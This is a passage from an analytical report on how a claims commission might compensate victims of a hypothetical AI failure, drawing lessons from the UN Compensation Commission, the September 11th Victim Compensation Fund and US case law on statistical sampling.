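But these models predicted what people had claimed rather than what they had lost. If most claimants from one country exaggerated by a third, the model's predictions would include the exaggeration. An honest family that had owned unusually expensive furniture would receive less than it had lost. Gender and the government that filed the claim were also among the strongest predictors of property claims, so two people who had lost identical property could receive different amounts.

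The panel considered valuing a sample of claims individually and building the model on those results, but rejected this because the documents were often of little use for valuation and the goods varied too much. It compared the property model with outside data on people's wealth in Iraq and Kuwait and found that the two generally agreed. This makes widespread exaggeration less likely, but the model could still undervalue the belongings of a family with unusually good furniture.

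A commission for the AI disaster might be able to use the method the panel rejected. Examiners could use supplier invoices and tax returns to establish the real losses of 20,000 randomly chosen traders. A model could then estimate the other traders' losses from the type of goods, the size of the business and the hours without power.

The panel recommended paying 62,121 of the 62,337 claims, for a total of $425 million, or an average of about $6,800. It rejected only 216, partly because it had put the easiest claims in this group and left deaths, injuries and other complicated cases for individual review. The formulas mainly led to smaller awards rather than rejections.

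### The legal argument over sampling

The UNCC could use sampling because its Governing Council had expressly allowed it. American courts have had no such permission, and their judges have disagreed about sampling for decades.

In *Cimino v. Raymark*, a Texas judge faced 2,298 asbestos cases in which the defendants threatened to fight every trial over damages. *Statistical Adjudication* (Bone, 1993) describes his solution. He divided the cases into five disease groups and held jury trials for 160 randomly chosen plaintiffs, who received what their juries awarded, with some reductions by the judge. Everyone else received the average for their group. The UNCC panel on departure claims cited the case as a precedent in 1995.

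*Hilao v. Marcos* went further the following year. A jury had found the estate of Ferdinand Marcos, the former Philippine president, liable for torture, killings and disappearances. A court-appointed expert reviewed 137 randomly chosen claims out of about 9,500, found six invalid, and used the results to recommend damages for the whole group. A federal appeals court upheld the method by two votes to one, partly because the estate's main interest was in the total it would have to pay. By the formula above, the margin of error for the share of valid claims was about 3.4 percentage points. The estimate of average damages was probably less certain because the victims' injuries varied so much.

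Courts then turned against sampling. In 1998 another appeals court overturned the *Cimino* plan, partly because the plan denied the defendants a jury's decision on each plaintiff's damages. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a sex-discrimination case, the Supreme Court rejected a similar plan as "Trial by Formula". The Court was more lenient in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), where the employer had not recorded how long its workers spent putting on protective gear. It let the workers use an average from a sample because each worker could have relied on the same evidence in an individual lawsuit. It still did not allow judges to try a few cases and apply the results to everyone else.

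The two main objections to sampling are that it can give people the wrong amount and that it denies most of them a chance to present their own case. Michael Saks and Peter Blanck, two early supporters, argued that sampling could make decisions more accurate. This is possible if the claims are similar and juries are erratic. If every claim is worth $100,000 and juries award anything from $50,000 to $150,000, the average of many verdicts will usually be closer to $100,000 than a single verdict. But if the claims are worth between $20,000 and $180,000, the average will be wrong for most people.

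Bone concluded that sampling sacrifices a good deal of accuracy but can be justified when courts lack the resources to try every case. He treated participation as a separate question, since people may value being heard even if it does not change the result. Being heard matters much more to a torture victim than to someone who lost $2,000 worth of fish.

The strongest reply to both objections is that individual hearings may not be a realistic alternative. Bone describes a lawsuit in which the US government tried to recover from an insurer as many as four million mistaken Medicare payments, worth up to $223 million, or about $56 each. A court-appointed official rejected sampling and insisted on deciding every claim separately, although a single hearing would cost far more than $56. Sampling was also easier to defend here than in *Cimino* because there was only one plaintiff and one defendant.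 Only the total mattered, and no individual claimant would have received an average instead of the value of their own claim.

### Pooling claims voluntarily

Abramowicz's *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications* (2025) proposes a way around the Supreme Court's objections. Victims would voluntarily pool their claims in a partnership or trust and agree in advance how to share the proceeds. The pool would bring one lawsuit and present evidence from a random sample of its members' cases, much as companies already use survey evidence. The court would not have to award money to individuals whose evidence it had never heard.

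Abramowicz intends people with strong claims to bargain for larger shares. This works best for a few hundred people with lawyers, because five million strangers in 40 countries could not negotiate with each other.

A commission could instead let claimants choose on the claim form between a quick payment based on the sample and an individual examination. The best-documented claimants would tend to leave the pool. Suppose everyone initially expects $1,600, and 2 million people with valid claims choose an examination to get the full $2,000. Only 3 million of the remaining 4.25 million claims are valid, so the correct average payment falls to about $1,410, which gives more people a reason to leave. Slightly reducing awards for those who choose an examination, or making them wait a long time, would discourage this, but it would also penalise people for proving their losses.

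An international commission would not have to follow *Wal-Mart*. Its founding treaty could authorise sampling, as the UNCC's rules did. A national court might still refuse to enforce the awards if the developer, like Iraq at the UNCC, had no real chance to test the samples.

### What automated review could add

Florence and Gurney, who designed computer systems for asbestos and other mass-injury claims, gave a warning that is still useful in *The Computerization of Mass Tort Settlement Facilities* (1990). Computers could save the most money in checking and valuing claims, but this was also where they most often disappointed. An organisation had to decide how it would judge claims before it bought a system to do it.

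By 2026 AI models could do much of the work that the UNCC gave to its staff and data-entry firm. They can read photographed receipts in many languages and detect when two people have submitted the same one. They could also check each claim against the electricity records and draft a decision. The legal scholar Peter Salib has proposed using AI models in class actions instead of conventional statistics, in response to the Supreme Court's objections.

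The commission could let an AI model approve the clear cases and send the rest to human examiners, so that only people could reject a claim. If the model sent the examiners all 1.25 million invalid claims and 5 percent of the valid ones, they would have 1.5 million files to examine. The 1,000 examiners could finish in 18 months instead of more than six years.

An AI model reviewing claims would still make mistakes, and they could be worse than human ones because a thousand examiners make different errors, while a single model can repeat the same one. If it misread handwritten receipts in one alphabet, it could delay claims from an entire region. The commission could catch this by having people recheck random samples from every country and language group without seeing the model's answer. Fraud would be harder to control, because claimants could use AI to fake receipts and photographs. The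 commission would therefore have to rely more on records that claimants cannot alter, such as electricity companies' records.

Victims would have good reasons to distrust the process. One AI model has cost them their stock or wages, and another is now being used to judge whether they are telling the truth. They may suspect that the first model's developer built the second, or that both have the same faults. The developer also benefits from low awards, so the commission should not use the developer's model or anything built on it.

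Florence and Gurney, writing about people injured by asbestos and defective medical devices, warned that claimants who felt nobody had properly reviewed their cases might turn to public criticism and lawsuits. A refusal letter should therefore identify the record that counted against the claimant, such as a log showing that her street had electricity all week, and include contact details for a person who can correct it.

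Many of the small claims would not need an AI model. Florence and Gurney compared overcomplicated claims systems to building a jumbo jet when a bicycle would do. The commission needs only a list of the streets that lost power to find out whether the market trader's street was among them, and she could check the list herself.

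## Fixed sums and individually measured awards

Once a commission has confirmed that the market trader's street lost power, it must decide how much to pay her. It can pay everyone in her position the same amount or work out what each person lost. The UNCC paid fixed sums for the simplest claims and assessed the rest individually. The VCF assessed almost every loss individually, and the man who ran it later doubted whether that was wise.

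### The UNCC's six categories

The Governing Council divided claims into six categories, which McGovern lists:

| Category | Claimants | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | People who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait | $2,500 each, up to $5,000 per family; more for those who gave up all other claims |
| B | People with a serious injury, or whose spouse, child or parent died | $2,500 each, up to $10,000 per family for deaths |
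| C | Individuals with losses up to $100,000 | Measured loss |
| D | Individuals with larger losses | Measured loss |
| E | Companies | Measured loss |
| F | Governments and international organisations | Measured loss |

A claimant could receive more than one fixed payment. Under the first decision of the UN Compensation Commission, a woman who fled Kuwait, suffered a serious injury and lost her husband could collect $7,500. If she had three children, she and the children could together collect $10,000 for his death. This was the maximum for a family, so a claim by his parents would not have increased the total.

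A family that had fled could take up to $5,000 and still claim for a lost car or salary, or take up to $8,000 and give up its claims in every other category. The extra $3,000 was worth taking for a family that had lost little else or had no documents, and the UNCC then didn't have to examine a second claim from that family.

People claiming for death or injury did not have to make this choice. The Governing Council treated these payments as interim relief, so a family could collect the fixed sum quickly and claim the rest of its loss in category C or D. Someone who had lost $150,000 could claim it all in category D, or claim the first $100,000 in the faster category C and the rest in D.

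The late payments to the bedoun were also fixed sums. The Governing Council approved them after staff examined a sample of claims and found real losses (United Nations Compensation Commission, 2004).

According to the United Nations Compensation Commission (1994), one of the Governing Council's basic principles was to treat similar claimants equally "within each category". The principle did not apply between categories, and a family with good records could recover far more than a neighbour who had lost the same things but could prove only that she had left the country.

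McGovern compared many compensation programmes and noticed that they tend to pay equal amounts when people see the harm as collective bad luck, and individually assessed amounts when someone is to blame. The UNCC only partly fits this pattern. Iraq was plainly to blame, yet hundreds of thousands of people received fixed sums, mainly because there were too many of them to assess individually.

### How the September 11th fund calculated an award

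Congress created the VCF eleven days after the attacks, in a law meant to save the airlines from collapse. The law limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and offered victims public money as an alternative to suing. FindLaw's *The Special Master's Report on the September 11th Victims Compensation Fund* notes that anyone who filed a claim waived the right to sue. Claimants could still sue people who had knowingly taken part in the plot. Congress set no limit on the total or on any single award. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund as its Special Master, decided each amount, and no court could review his decisions.

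Feinberg, Biros and colleagues (2016), in *Final Report of the Special Master*, set out the formula for deaths. In outline, it was:

Award = lost earnings + pain and suffering − insurance, pensions and similar benefits

To estimate lost earnings, the staff started with the victim's recent pay and subtracted tax. They added employer benefits, projected the total over a normal working life, and subtracted amounts for possible unemployment and for what the victim would have spent on himself. They then converted the result into a lump sum payable immediately.

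For example, suppose an office manager aged 40 earned $60,000 a year and left a wife and two children. A simplified version of the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Annual salary after 20 percent tax | $48,000 |
| With $4,800 of pension contributions and health insurance | $52,800 |
| After a 3 percent deduction for the risk of unemployment | $51,200 |
| After a 15 percent deduction for his own spending | $43,500 |
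| Over 25 more years of work | $1.09 million |
| Pain and suffering: $250,000 for him, $100,000 for each of his wife and children | $550,000 |
| Total loss | $1.64 million |
| Life insurance and other benefits | −$490,000 |
| **Award** | **$1.15 million** |

The man is invented, and the tax rate, the 15 percent and the 25 years are assumed round figures. In the table, his future pay rises are also assumed to cancel out the interest his family could earn on the money, but the fund calculated the two separately. The $490,000 deduction is about 30 percent of the loss, the average for victims who earned between $25,000 and $100,000.

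Feinberg used the same $250,000 for nearly every death because he had no fair way to decide that one victim had suffered more than another. The figure roughly matched what the federal government already paid when a soldier or police officer died on duty.

He also made several choices that narrowed the gaps between families' awards. The standard formula ignored income above $231,000 a year, although families could ask for a hearing and argue for more. The staff applied men's figures for working life and pay growth to women too, because women's figures were lower. Even so, the families of female victims received an average of $1.44 million and those of male victims $2.28 million, probably in large part because the formula still started from each victim's pay.

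The deductions for insurance reduced awards by 29 percent overall and saved the Treasury $2.9 billion. They were among the most contentious rules, and families who had paid for life insurance felt punished for planning ahead. Feinberg did not deduct gifts from charities, because donors might otherwise have waited until the fund had paid.

Deducting insurance payouts from awards is easier to defend when taxpayers are paying than when a wrongdoer is. If the commission in the AI example made this deduction, the insurance a bereaved family had paid for would reduce what the developer owes, unless the insurer could claim the deducted amount in the family's place.

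### Who joined the fund and who sued

The fund finished its work in 33 months. It paid $6.0 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and $1.05 billion to 2,680 injured people. The average death award after deductions was $2,082,128 and the median was $1,677,633, according to the Department of Justice (2005). No family received less than $250,000, and the largest death award was $7.1 million, according to KVIA. Injury awards ranged from $500 to $8.6 million. The largest went to a 33-year-old woman crushed by debris at the World Trade Center, according to Insurance Journal (2004).

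Awards varied much less than incomes did. Families of victims who had earned under $25,000 a year received an average of about $1.1 million. Families of victims who had earned over $2 million, at least 80 times as much, received an average of about $6.3 million, or about six times as much.

About 97 percent of bereaved families took the fund's money. Some of the remaining families, roughly 90 in all, sued airlines and others for negligence instead. The last lawsuit over a death settled in 2011, ten years after the attacks.

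Congress had made suing less attractive by limiting the airlines' liability, so the high participation rate does not prove that families thought the awards were fair. But Feinberg and colleagues also credit personal contact for participation. The staff held nearly 4,000 hearings and meetings, helped people find documents, and told them roughly what to expect before they gave up the right to sue.

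### Feinberg's case for equal payments

Feinberg called the fund an "unqualified success", but argued in the same report that giving every family the same amount might be better. Firefighters' widows had asked him why stockbrokers' widows were getting more money, and many families took a smaller award as a judgment on the person they had lost. Emergency workers' families were especially likely to question the differences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sept. 11 Victims Fund Is Declared an Overall Success*. Equal payments would also have been quicker, since the staff would have had to decide only who was eligible, without predicting how a 28-year-old trader's career would have turned out.

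He acknowledged the main objection, that the same sum means something different to a banker's family than to a waiter's. A family with a large mortgage and three children at university might have to sell its home even after receiving an amount that would leave another family comfortable.

Sebok (2004), in *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups*, thought equal payments would probably have made the fund much less successful. The fund's figures support this view. If it had divided the same $6.0 billion equally, each family would have received $2.08 million. The 476 families of victims who earned $200,000 or more received about $4.05 million on average, so they would have received about half as much. These families also had the most to gain from suing. If they had all gone to court, participation would have fallen from 97 percent to about 81 percent.

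Feinberg expected Congress to choose a less generous flat payment, closer to $250,000. That was the least any bereaved family received, so nobody would have been better off than under the formula. He therefore said that a modest flat payment should leave families free to sue. If Congress wanted them to give up that right, it would have to pay more.

Both have a point, because they were judging the fund by different goals. Equal payments suit a government that wants to express sympathy and get money out quickly, but they do little to persuade high earners' families not to sue. When Congress later reopened the fund, it kept individual awards but limited their size, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*.

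### Which losses are worth measuring

The VCF cost $86.9 million to run, or about $15,600 for each successful claim. That was only 1.2 percent of the money it awarded, partly because the awards were large and partly because Feinberg's firm worked for free.

The same cost per claim would have very different effects in the invented AI disaster:

| Claims | Cost of individual assessment | Share of valid losses |
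|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 deaths | $156 million | 3 percent |
| 200,000 injuries | $3.1 billion | 31 percent |
| 5 million small losses | $78 billion | 780 percent |

The commission can assess every death individually but needs fixed sums for the small claims. For injuries, it could combine the two methods. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund gave similar amounts for pain and suffering to people with similar injuries, and the commission could extend this into a scale with a fixed payment for each level of severity. It could then assess individually only the people with the worst injuries, such as those who will need care for life.

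### One payment or two for small losses

The simplest fixed payment for the small claims would be $2,000, the average valid loss. Suppose that half of the 5 million people with valid claims lost $500 and the other half lost $3,500. A flat $2,000 would cost $10 billion, the same as paying everyone what they lost, but every payment would be wrong by $1,500. In total, the people who lost $500 would be overpaid by $3.75 billion, and those who lost $3,500 would be underpaid by the same amount.

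Two fixed payments could solve this. Anyone in a blackout area would get $500 without showing what they had lost, and people who showed that they belonged in the higher group would get $3,500. If the commission sorted everyone correctly, every payment would be right and the total would still be $10 billion.

It would not sort everyone correctly, of course. Suppose a fifth of the people who lost $3,500 could not prove it, and a tenth of those who lost $500 got into the higher group anyway:

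| Rule | Total paid | Overpaid | Underpaid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $2,000 for everyone | $10 billion | $3.75 billion | $3.75 billion |
| Two payments, sorted perfectly | $10 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Two payments, with the errors above | $9.25 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion |

Even with these errors, using two payment levels would misallocate much less money than a flat payment. In this example, it would be more accurate as long as the commission sorted more than half of the people correctly. But each error would be larger, and the 500,000 people wrongly placed in the lower group, who would receive $500 for a loss of $3,500, would reasonably prefer the flat $2,000.

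Claimants should prove that they qualify for the higher payment with a document that existed before the disaster and that people with large losses tend to have, such as a trading licence, a business electricity account or a payslip from an employer that had to close. They would not have to list each item they lost. The commission could check many of these documents against official records and accept a statement from a traders' association where records were poor.

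Real losses would not divide neatly into two groups. The flat payment would match the market trader's $2,000 loss, while each of the two tiered payments would differ from it by $1,500. Adding a third tier of $2,000 would cover her loss exactly but give people another boundary to argue about. Germany's forced-labour programme also used tiers, based on what people had endured.

If claimants could choose between a fixed sum and proving their actual loss, those with the largest losses would reject the fixed sum, just as they would opt out of sampling. With a fixed sum of $2,000, the bill could rise from $10 billion to $13.75 billion, because everyone who had lost $500 would still take the $2,000. An optional payment of $500 would avoid this, because nobody could gain by choosing it over compensation for their actual loss.

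### What a death is worth in different countries

Neither the UNCC nor the VCF fully answers the hardest valuation question in the example. The VCF compensated for the deaths of people from many countries, but only 30 of the 2,880 victims had lived outside the United States, so it rarely had to compare American pay with much lower pay elsewhere. The UNCC paid the same $2,500 for a death whatever the victim's nationality, and families could receive more if they proved a larger loss. The $2,500 served as a floor, but it was so low that a family with well-documented losses would receive most of its compensation from the additions.

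Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 people who died in the AI disaster lived in rich countries, where a court would value the average death at $1.7 million. The other 8,000 lived in poorer countries, where the average would be $200,000. The total for all 10,000 deaths is the $5 billion in the example.

| Method | Each death in a rich country | Each death elsewhere | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Local income | $1.7 million | $200,000 | $5 billion |
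| One world figure, at the average | $500,000 | $500,000 | $5 billion |
| One world figure, at the rich-country level | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | $17 billion |
| $250,000 for everyone, plus half the local value | $1.1 million | $350,000 | $5 billion |
| Local income, with a $300,000 minimum | $1.7 million | $300,000 | $5.8 billion |

The case for using local income is that compensation should replace the support a family has lost. If the victim in the poorer country earned $8,000 a year and the one in the rich country earned $68,000, both families would get 25 years' pay, and each could roughly maintain its standard of living.

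But the same AI failure would then cost the developer eight and a half times as much when it killed someone in a rich country as when it killed someone in a poor one. If developers knew this in advance, they would have a financial reason to test risky products in poorer countries first. Many people would also be offended if an international body put a lower price on a life because of where the person lived, much as the firefighters' widows objected to differences within one city.

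A single world figure of $500,000 would remove the difference without raising the total, by moving $2.4 billion from families in rich countries to families elsewhere. A family in a rich country would get about seven years of the victim's pay, and a family elsewhere would get more than 60. Governments of rich countries would struggle to defend this to bereaved citizens, some of whom would sue at home instead if the treaty let them. Raising every award to the rich-country level would avoid that dispute, but awards for deaths alone would then take more than two-fifths of the $40 billion the commission can reach immediately.

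A minimum award with additions is the best compromise because it separates two kinds of loss, as the VCF's formula did. The part of the award for losing a husband or a daughter can be the same everywhere because that loss does not depend on income. Families can separately prove lost financial support, which varies with income. Paying $250,000 for every death plus half the local value keeps the total at $5 billion, but families in rich countries would get $600,000 less than their own courts would award.

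The $300,000 minimum would be easier for governments to accept, since no family would receive less than its local value. It would cost an extra $800 million, or 0.4 percent of all valid losses in the example. The treaty would have to authorise the extra money explicitly, because it goes beyond what a local court would allow. Families in rich countries would still receive nearly six times as much as the others.

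Whatever the floor, the commission would need rules for people whose income was not typical of their home country or who had no income. If the Filipino nurse working in Milan had died, her family in Manila would have lost an Italian salary, so the commission should base their award on that salary. For children, the VCF used the average American wage, which was $32,864 in 2000. A commission covering 40 countries could use one international wage for every child, since nobody knows where a six-year-old would have worked or what she would have earned.

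## Claims for environmental and public-health damage

The UNCC let governments claim for environmental damage even if nobody lost income from it, as when oil kills salt-marsh crabs that nobody was selling. Governments could also claim for the cost of cleaning up the damage and of treating people made ill by the pollution. The UNCC called all of these F4 claims. In *Legal Liability for Environmental Damage* (2016), Payne, who had been legal counsel to the UNCC's environmental claims programme, notes that earlier claims commissions had generally excluded environmental damage, and calls its inclusion a new step in international law.

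The Gulf War caused a great deal of environmental and public-health damage. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells and poured millions of barrels of oil into the sea. Military vehicles broke up the desert surface, and refugees used up scarce water and pasture in neighbouring countries.

### What governments could claim for

Iraq objected to paying for the benefits lost while a beach or marsh recovered. It argued that international law covers only losses that can be assessed in money, and that even a small award of this kind would be a "revolutionary change". It did not deny that governments could claim for reasonable restoration work or for lost fish and crops, which have a market price.

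In its 2005 *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners*, the UN Compensation Commission's F4 panel rejected Iraq's argument that only damage to resources with a commercial value could be compensated. Resolution 687 had made Iraq liable for "any direct loss", including environmental damage, and the panel found no such limit in it. The panel also saw no reason to deny a government compensation just because the damage was temporary.

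Iraq also argued that governments could recover only the health costs of monitoring and screening, because the Governing Council had listed no others. The panel thought it illogical to pay a government for finding an illness but not for treating it, so it let governments recover the cost of dealing with health problems that the environmental damage had caused. It also let them claim for deaths and reduced quality of life, provided nobody was compensated twice for the same injury. They could not claim for mental pain and anguish, because the Governing Council had reserved those payments for individuals.

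The panel relied on the wording of Resolution 687, so governments writing a treaty after an AI disaster could not assume that the treaty would cover damage without a market price. They would have to include such damage expressly.

### Studies first, then repairs

The UNCC left the environmental claims until last and began its formal review of them in 2000, nine years after the war. Governments by then needed good evidence of old damage, so the Governing Council gave priority to 107 claims for monitoring and assessment, whose results governments could use in their larger claims. Five countries received $243 million for work such as surveying oiled shorelines, testing fish for pollutants and checking groundwater that refugees might have polluted.

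The second group consisted of 30 claims for emergency response. Kuwait received $688 million for removing more than 1.6 million landmines and 109,000 tonnes of other ordnance. Countries far from the Gulf, including Australia, Canada and Germany, also filed claims, according to the UN Compensation Commission (2002). They had sent experts and equipment to help with the oil spills and assess the damage.

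The largest claims came last and covered clean-up, restoration, lost natural resources and public health. Payne's totals for all F4 claims, and the results of some of the main groups, were:

| Claims | Sought | Awarded | Share awarded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitoring and assessment, five countries | about $1 billion | $243 million | 24 percent |
| Kuwait, first group of clean-up claims | $5.24 billion | $685 million | 13 percent |
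| Saudi Arabia, first group of clean-up claims | $4.77 billion | $463 million | 10 percent |
| Iran, damage to land, sea, cultural sites and health | over $13.5 billion | $27 million | 0.2 percent |
| **All 168 F4 claims** | **$84.9 billion** | **$5.26 billion** | **6 percent** |

The panel made awards on 109 of the 168 claims. Kuwait received around $3 billion for restoration projects, according to the publisher Tudor Rose. Together with its awards for mine clearance, that was about 70 percent of the total the UNCC awarded for F4 claims.

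### Cleaning the Saudi coast

Saudi Arabia claimed $4.75 billion to clean 73 square kilometres of its Gulf coast, about $65 per square metre. It received a tenth of what it claimed, for reasons given in the UN Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (2003).

The evidence of damage was strong. Saudi Arabia had used money from the first group of awards to survey the affected shoreline, collecting data at more than 19,500 sites. It also chemically fingerprinted the oil in over 3,000 sediment samples and found that most of it was Kuwaiti. Saudi Arabia had already lowered its claim because the survey found less contaminated sediment than it had thought there was.

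Iraq replied that the Gulf had been polluted before the war. A damaged Iranian well had spilled 1.9 million barrels of oil there in 1983. Iraq also cited a European study that found most habitats in one area recovering well by 1995, and blamed Saudi Arabia for leaving the oil in place for 12 years. The panel accepted that some of the coast had improved, but found large areas with little or no recovery. It concluded that the overwhelming majority of the remaining oil came from the invasion and occupation.

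The panel disagreed with Saudi Arabia mainly over the remedy. Saudi Arabia wanted to build sea walls, dig up all the visibly oily sediment, heat it to drive off the oil and put it back. The panel's experts, who included marine biologists and coastal engineers, inspected the coast and thought that so much digging and construction could destroy marshes that were already growing back.

They recommended leaving these areas alone. Elsewhere, workers would break up the oily crust, move some sediment down the beach for the waves to clean, and reopen blocked channels so the tide could reach the marshes. They would dig up only the worst patches and send that material to a landfill. The panel awarded $463 million for this plan, including long-term monitoring.

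The panel cut the claim from $4.75 billion to $463 million mainly because it preferred a cheaper plan, for which there was a good ecological case. But its report lists the changes without giving the saving from each, so a reader cannot check how the panel reached the lower figure.

The panel treated Kuwait's desert in much the same way. Kuwait asked for $4.04 billion to replant it and received $460 million. The panel relied more on natural regrowth and deducted a further amount because grazing animals and off-road drivers had caused some of the damage.

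### Habitat equivalency analysis

Because cleaning a marsh does not make up for the years when it was too oily for birds or fish, several governments used habitat equivalency analysis to calculate how much extra habitat would compensate for them.

Suppose an oil spill hits 100 hectares of marsh. The marsh immediately loses half of what it provides, such as food and shelter for wildlife, and then recovers steadily over ten years. Its average loss over the decade is 25 percent, so the total loss is:

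100 hectares × 25 percent × 10 years = 250 hectare-years

One hectare-year is what a healthy hectare provides in a year. Now suppose that a project could improve poor marsh elsewhere from 40 percent of full health to 90 percent for 25 years. Each hectare of the project would provide:

50 percent × 25 years = 12.5 hectare-years

Dividing 250 by 12.5 gives a project of 20 hectares. At $50,000 per hectare, the government would claim $1 million.

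Analysts normally also discount later years, because people value a marsh today more than a marsh in thirty years. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a project that starts ten years after the spill has to cover about 35 hectares and costs $1.7 million.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate and on an ecologist's estimate of how much a marsh has lost. Iraq called such methods "novel and untried" and pointed out that the international fund for oil-tanker spills had refused to pay on the basis of theoretical models. The panel answered that international law does not prescribe any one way of measuring damage, and that the aim was to restore what the wrongdoer had damaged or, if that was impossible, to provide an equivalent.

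The panel then based several awards on the cost of a suitable project. According to ASIL's *UN Commission Awards Compensation for Environmental and Public Health Damage*, these projects were a rangeland programme in Jordan and shoreline preserves in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The panel modified the governments' plans for all three. For Iranian pasture that refugees had damaged, it used the price of animal fodder instead. This method is much simpler, but it works only when someone sells a close substitute for what the environment had provided.

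### The Saudi health claim

Five governments claimed about $25 billion for damage to public health, of which Saudi Arabia claimed $19.9 billion. Its claim covered treatment for heart, lung and other diseases and for psychiatric illness, as well as additional deaths. Payne describes this claim as the largest to fail for lack of evidence.

To succeed, Saudi Arabia had to show that more people had fallen ill than otherwise would have, and that the war was the reason. The panel accepted that smoke and other effects of the war might have harmed people in the areas nearest the fighting, but it did not find enough evidence of illness or of a link to the war.

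It is difficult to prove that smoke caused additional lung disease, even when it did. Suppose a region normally has 10,000 hospital admissions for lung disease a year, give or take 500. If smoke causes 300 more, the increase is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Researchers could still find the effect by comparing smoky districts with clear ones, or smoky weeks with clear weeks, but they would need detailed health records from the time.

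This probably helps to explain why early funding for studies was so much more useful for the coast than it could have been for the health claim. The money reached governments ten years after the fires, when researchers could still sample oil in the mud but could no longer examine patients as they had been in 1991.

### Whether the awards were too low

Governments received about 6 percent of what they sought from the UNCC in F4 environmental claims. Governments and international organisations received about the same share in their other claims. By Payne's figures, they sought $157.4 billion in those claims and received $9.1 billion. Individuals received 37 percent of what they sought.

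Payne gives two main reasons for the gap in the F4 claims. Governments had trouble proving damage and its cause, partly because they lacked information about conditions before the war, and they greatly overstated the cost of repairs. Payne adds that weak evidence does not mean there was no damage, since a government may have failed to collect the right data at the time.

When the war had caused only part of the damage, the panel tried to estimate that part and pay for it, but it paid nothing if it could not make the estimate. Victims therefore bore the whole risk of missing data, even though data are hard to collect during a war. A commission could soften this strict rule by paying for the smallest share that the evidence supports. If the evidence showed that the war caused between 20 and 60 percent of the damage, the commission would pay for 20 percent, which is closer to the true share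 than zero is.

Still, the panel was right to be cautious about the largest claims. The Saudi health claim was nearly four times the total of all F4 awards. If the panel had approved it on suspicion alone, Iraq might have had to pay for decades of ordinary heart and lung disease.

### Checking how governments spent the money

A government awarded $463 million to clean a beach could spend the money on something else. In December 2003 Iraq asked the UNCC to monitor how governments used their environmental awards. Iran, Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia responded positively, according to the UN Compensation Commission (2005).

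The UN Compensation Commission's *Guidelines for the Follow-up Programme for Environmental Awards* (2005) set out the rules for the resulting follow-up programme. Each government ran its own projects, managed the money, and reported to the Commission on the technical work and the spending. Independent reviewers evaluated the projects, but the governments recommended experts for this role, which was an obvious weakness.

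De Silva (2016), a former legal officer in the UNCC's environmental unit, thinks the programme benefited from better relations between Iraq and its neighbours. In *Reflections on the United Nations Compensation Commission Experience*, De Silva gives part of the credit to Iraq's growing opportunity to contest these claims, with experts the UNCC paid for.

But Iraq took until about January 2010 to contribute enough to cover the environmental awards. In *International Conflict Related Environmental Claims*, de Silva (2014) blames the delay for damage that persisted long after the war. The UNCC ended its supervision around 2013, and a year later only some of the restoration was under way, according to de Silva.

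### Public losses in the invented disaster

The forty governments in the AI example have valid losses of $100 billion. Suppose they divide as follows:

| Loss | Valid amount | What a government should have to prove |
|---|---:|---|
| Emergency response | $15 billion | Spending above the normal level |
| Rebuilding public systems | $75 billion | Damage from the failure, and a reasonable repair plan |
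| Long-term health care and monitoring | $10 billion | Illness or risk from the failure, and the extra cost |

Emergency spending is the easiest to check. If a city's hospitals normally cost $30 million to run for nine days and this time cost $42 million, the claim is $12 million. If countries outside the forty sent generators or doctors, they should be able to claim too, as Australia and Canada did.

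Rebuilding accounts for three-quarters of the money and would cause the most argument. A government might ask for $2 billion to replace every hospital computer in the country. The commission's engineers might find that staff could restore most of the machines from backups, and that replacing the rest would cost $500 million. The engineers should look for the cheapest plan that gets the hospitals working properly again, much as the UNCC's experts did on the Saudi coast.

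Some power grids would already have been in poor condition. The UNCC panel planned full repairs and then charged Iraq only for its share. If a quarter of the work on a neglected grid was due anyway, the developer would pay for the other three-quarters. A government should also recover less if it left its hospitals connected to the AI model after learning how to isolate them. The panel made allowances for officials dealing with several emergencies at once, and an AI commission should do the same.

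Annual check-ups for all 200,000 injured people over ten years would cost $1 billion at $500 a visit. Treatment would account for most of the remaining cost. When a public hospital treats someone for free, the government should claim the cost of treatment and the patient should claim only their own losses.

Governments might also claim for services that people do not pay for directly. If the disaster cancelled 90,000 public cancer screenings, the commission could apply the idea behind habitat equivalency analysis and pay for 90,000 extra appointments. At $200 each, these would cost $18 million. A woman whose tumour grew while she waited would need to bring her own injury claim, because the extra appointments would not make up for that harm.

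The treaty should make repairs a condition of compensation from the start. The commission could choose the reviewers itself and release the rebuilding money in stages as they approve the work. The first payment would have to be fairly large, because a government needs money up front to rebuild a power station.

### Paying for evidence early

The UNCC's study money arrived a decade late. An AI commission should pay for studies within weeks, before it has examined a single claim.

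If the commission set aside $300 million, or $7.5 million for each government, victims would receive that much less, because only $40 billion is available. But since the commission can pay only twenty cents on the dollar, removing $1.5 billion of overstated losses from government claims would free the same $300 million for other claimants. That reduction equals 1.5 percent of the governments' valid losses, far less than the cuts made to the F4 claims.

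Speed would matter even more if someone used an AI model to help create a disease, because doctors would need to take samples while patients were still infected. The commission could then use the germ's genetic sequence to separate its victims from people with ordinary flu and decide which illnesses to count, much as the chemical fingerprint was used to separate Kuwaiti oil from older spills. Sequencing would not prove that an AI model had helped make the germ, so the commission would need the developer's records for that.

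A long failure of public services would not leave such distinctive evidence. People would miss medicines and operations, and some would become seriously ill months later. Researchers could compare hospitals that used the AI model with hospitals that did not. If late-stage cancer diagnoses rose by 12 percent at the first group and 4 percent at the second, the failure probably accounts for the 8-point difference. But this comparison is convincing only if the two groups had been following similar trends before the disaster, which only records from that period can show.

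Baseline health records might be on the same computers that the disaster disabled, so health ministries should keep offline copies. Poorer countries may not have such records at all, because many deaths there go unregistered. A commission that insisted on good baseline data would then compensate rich governments for harm that it could not detect in poorer countries. The first funding should go to household surveys in those countries, conducted while families still remember who died, when, and what treatment the dead had missed.

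## The respondent's right to be heard

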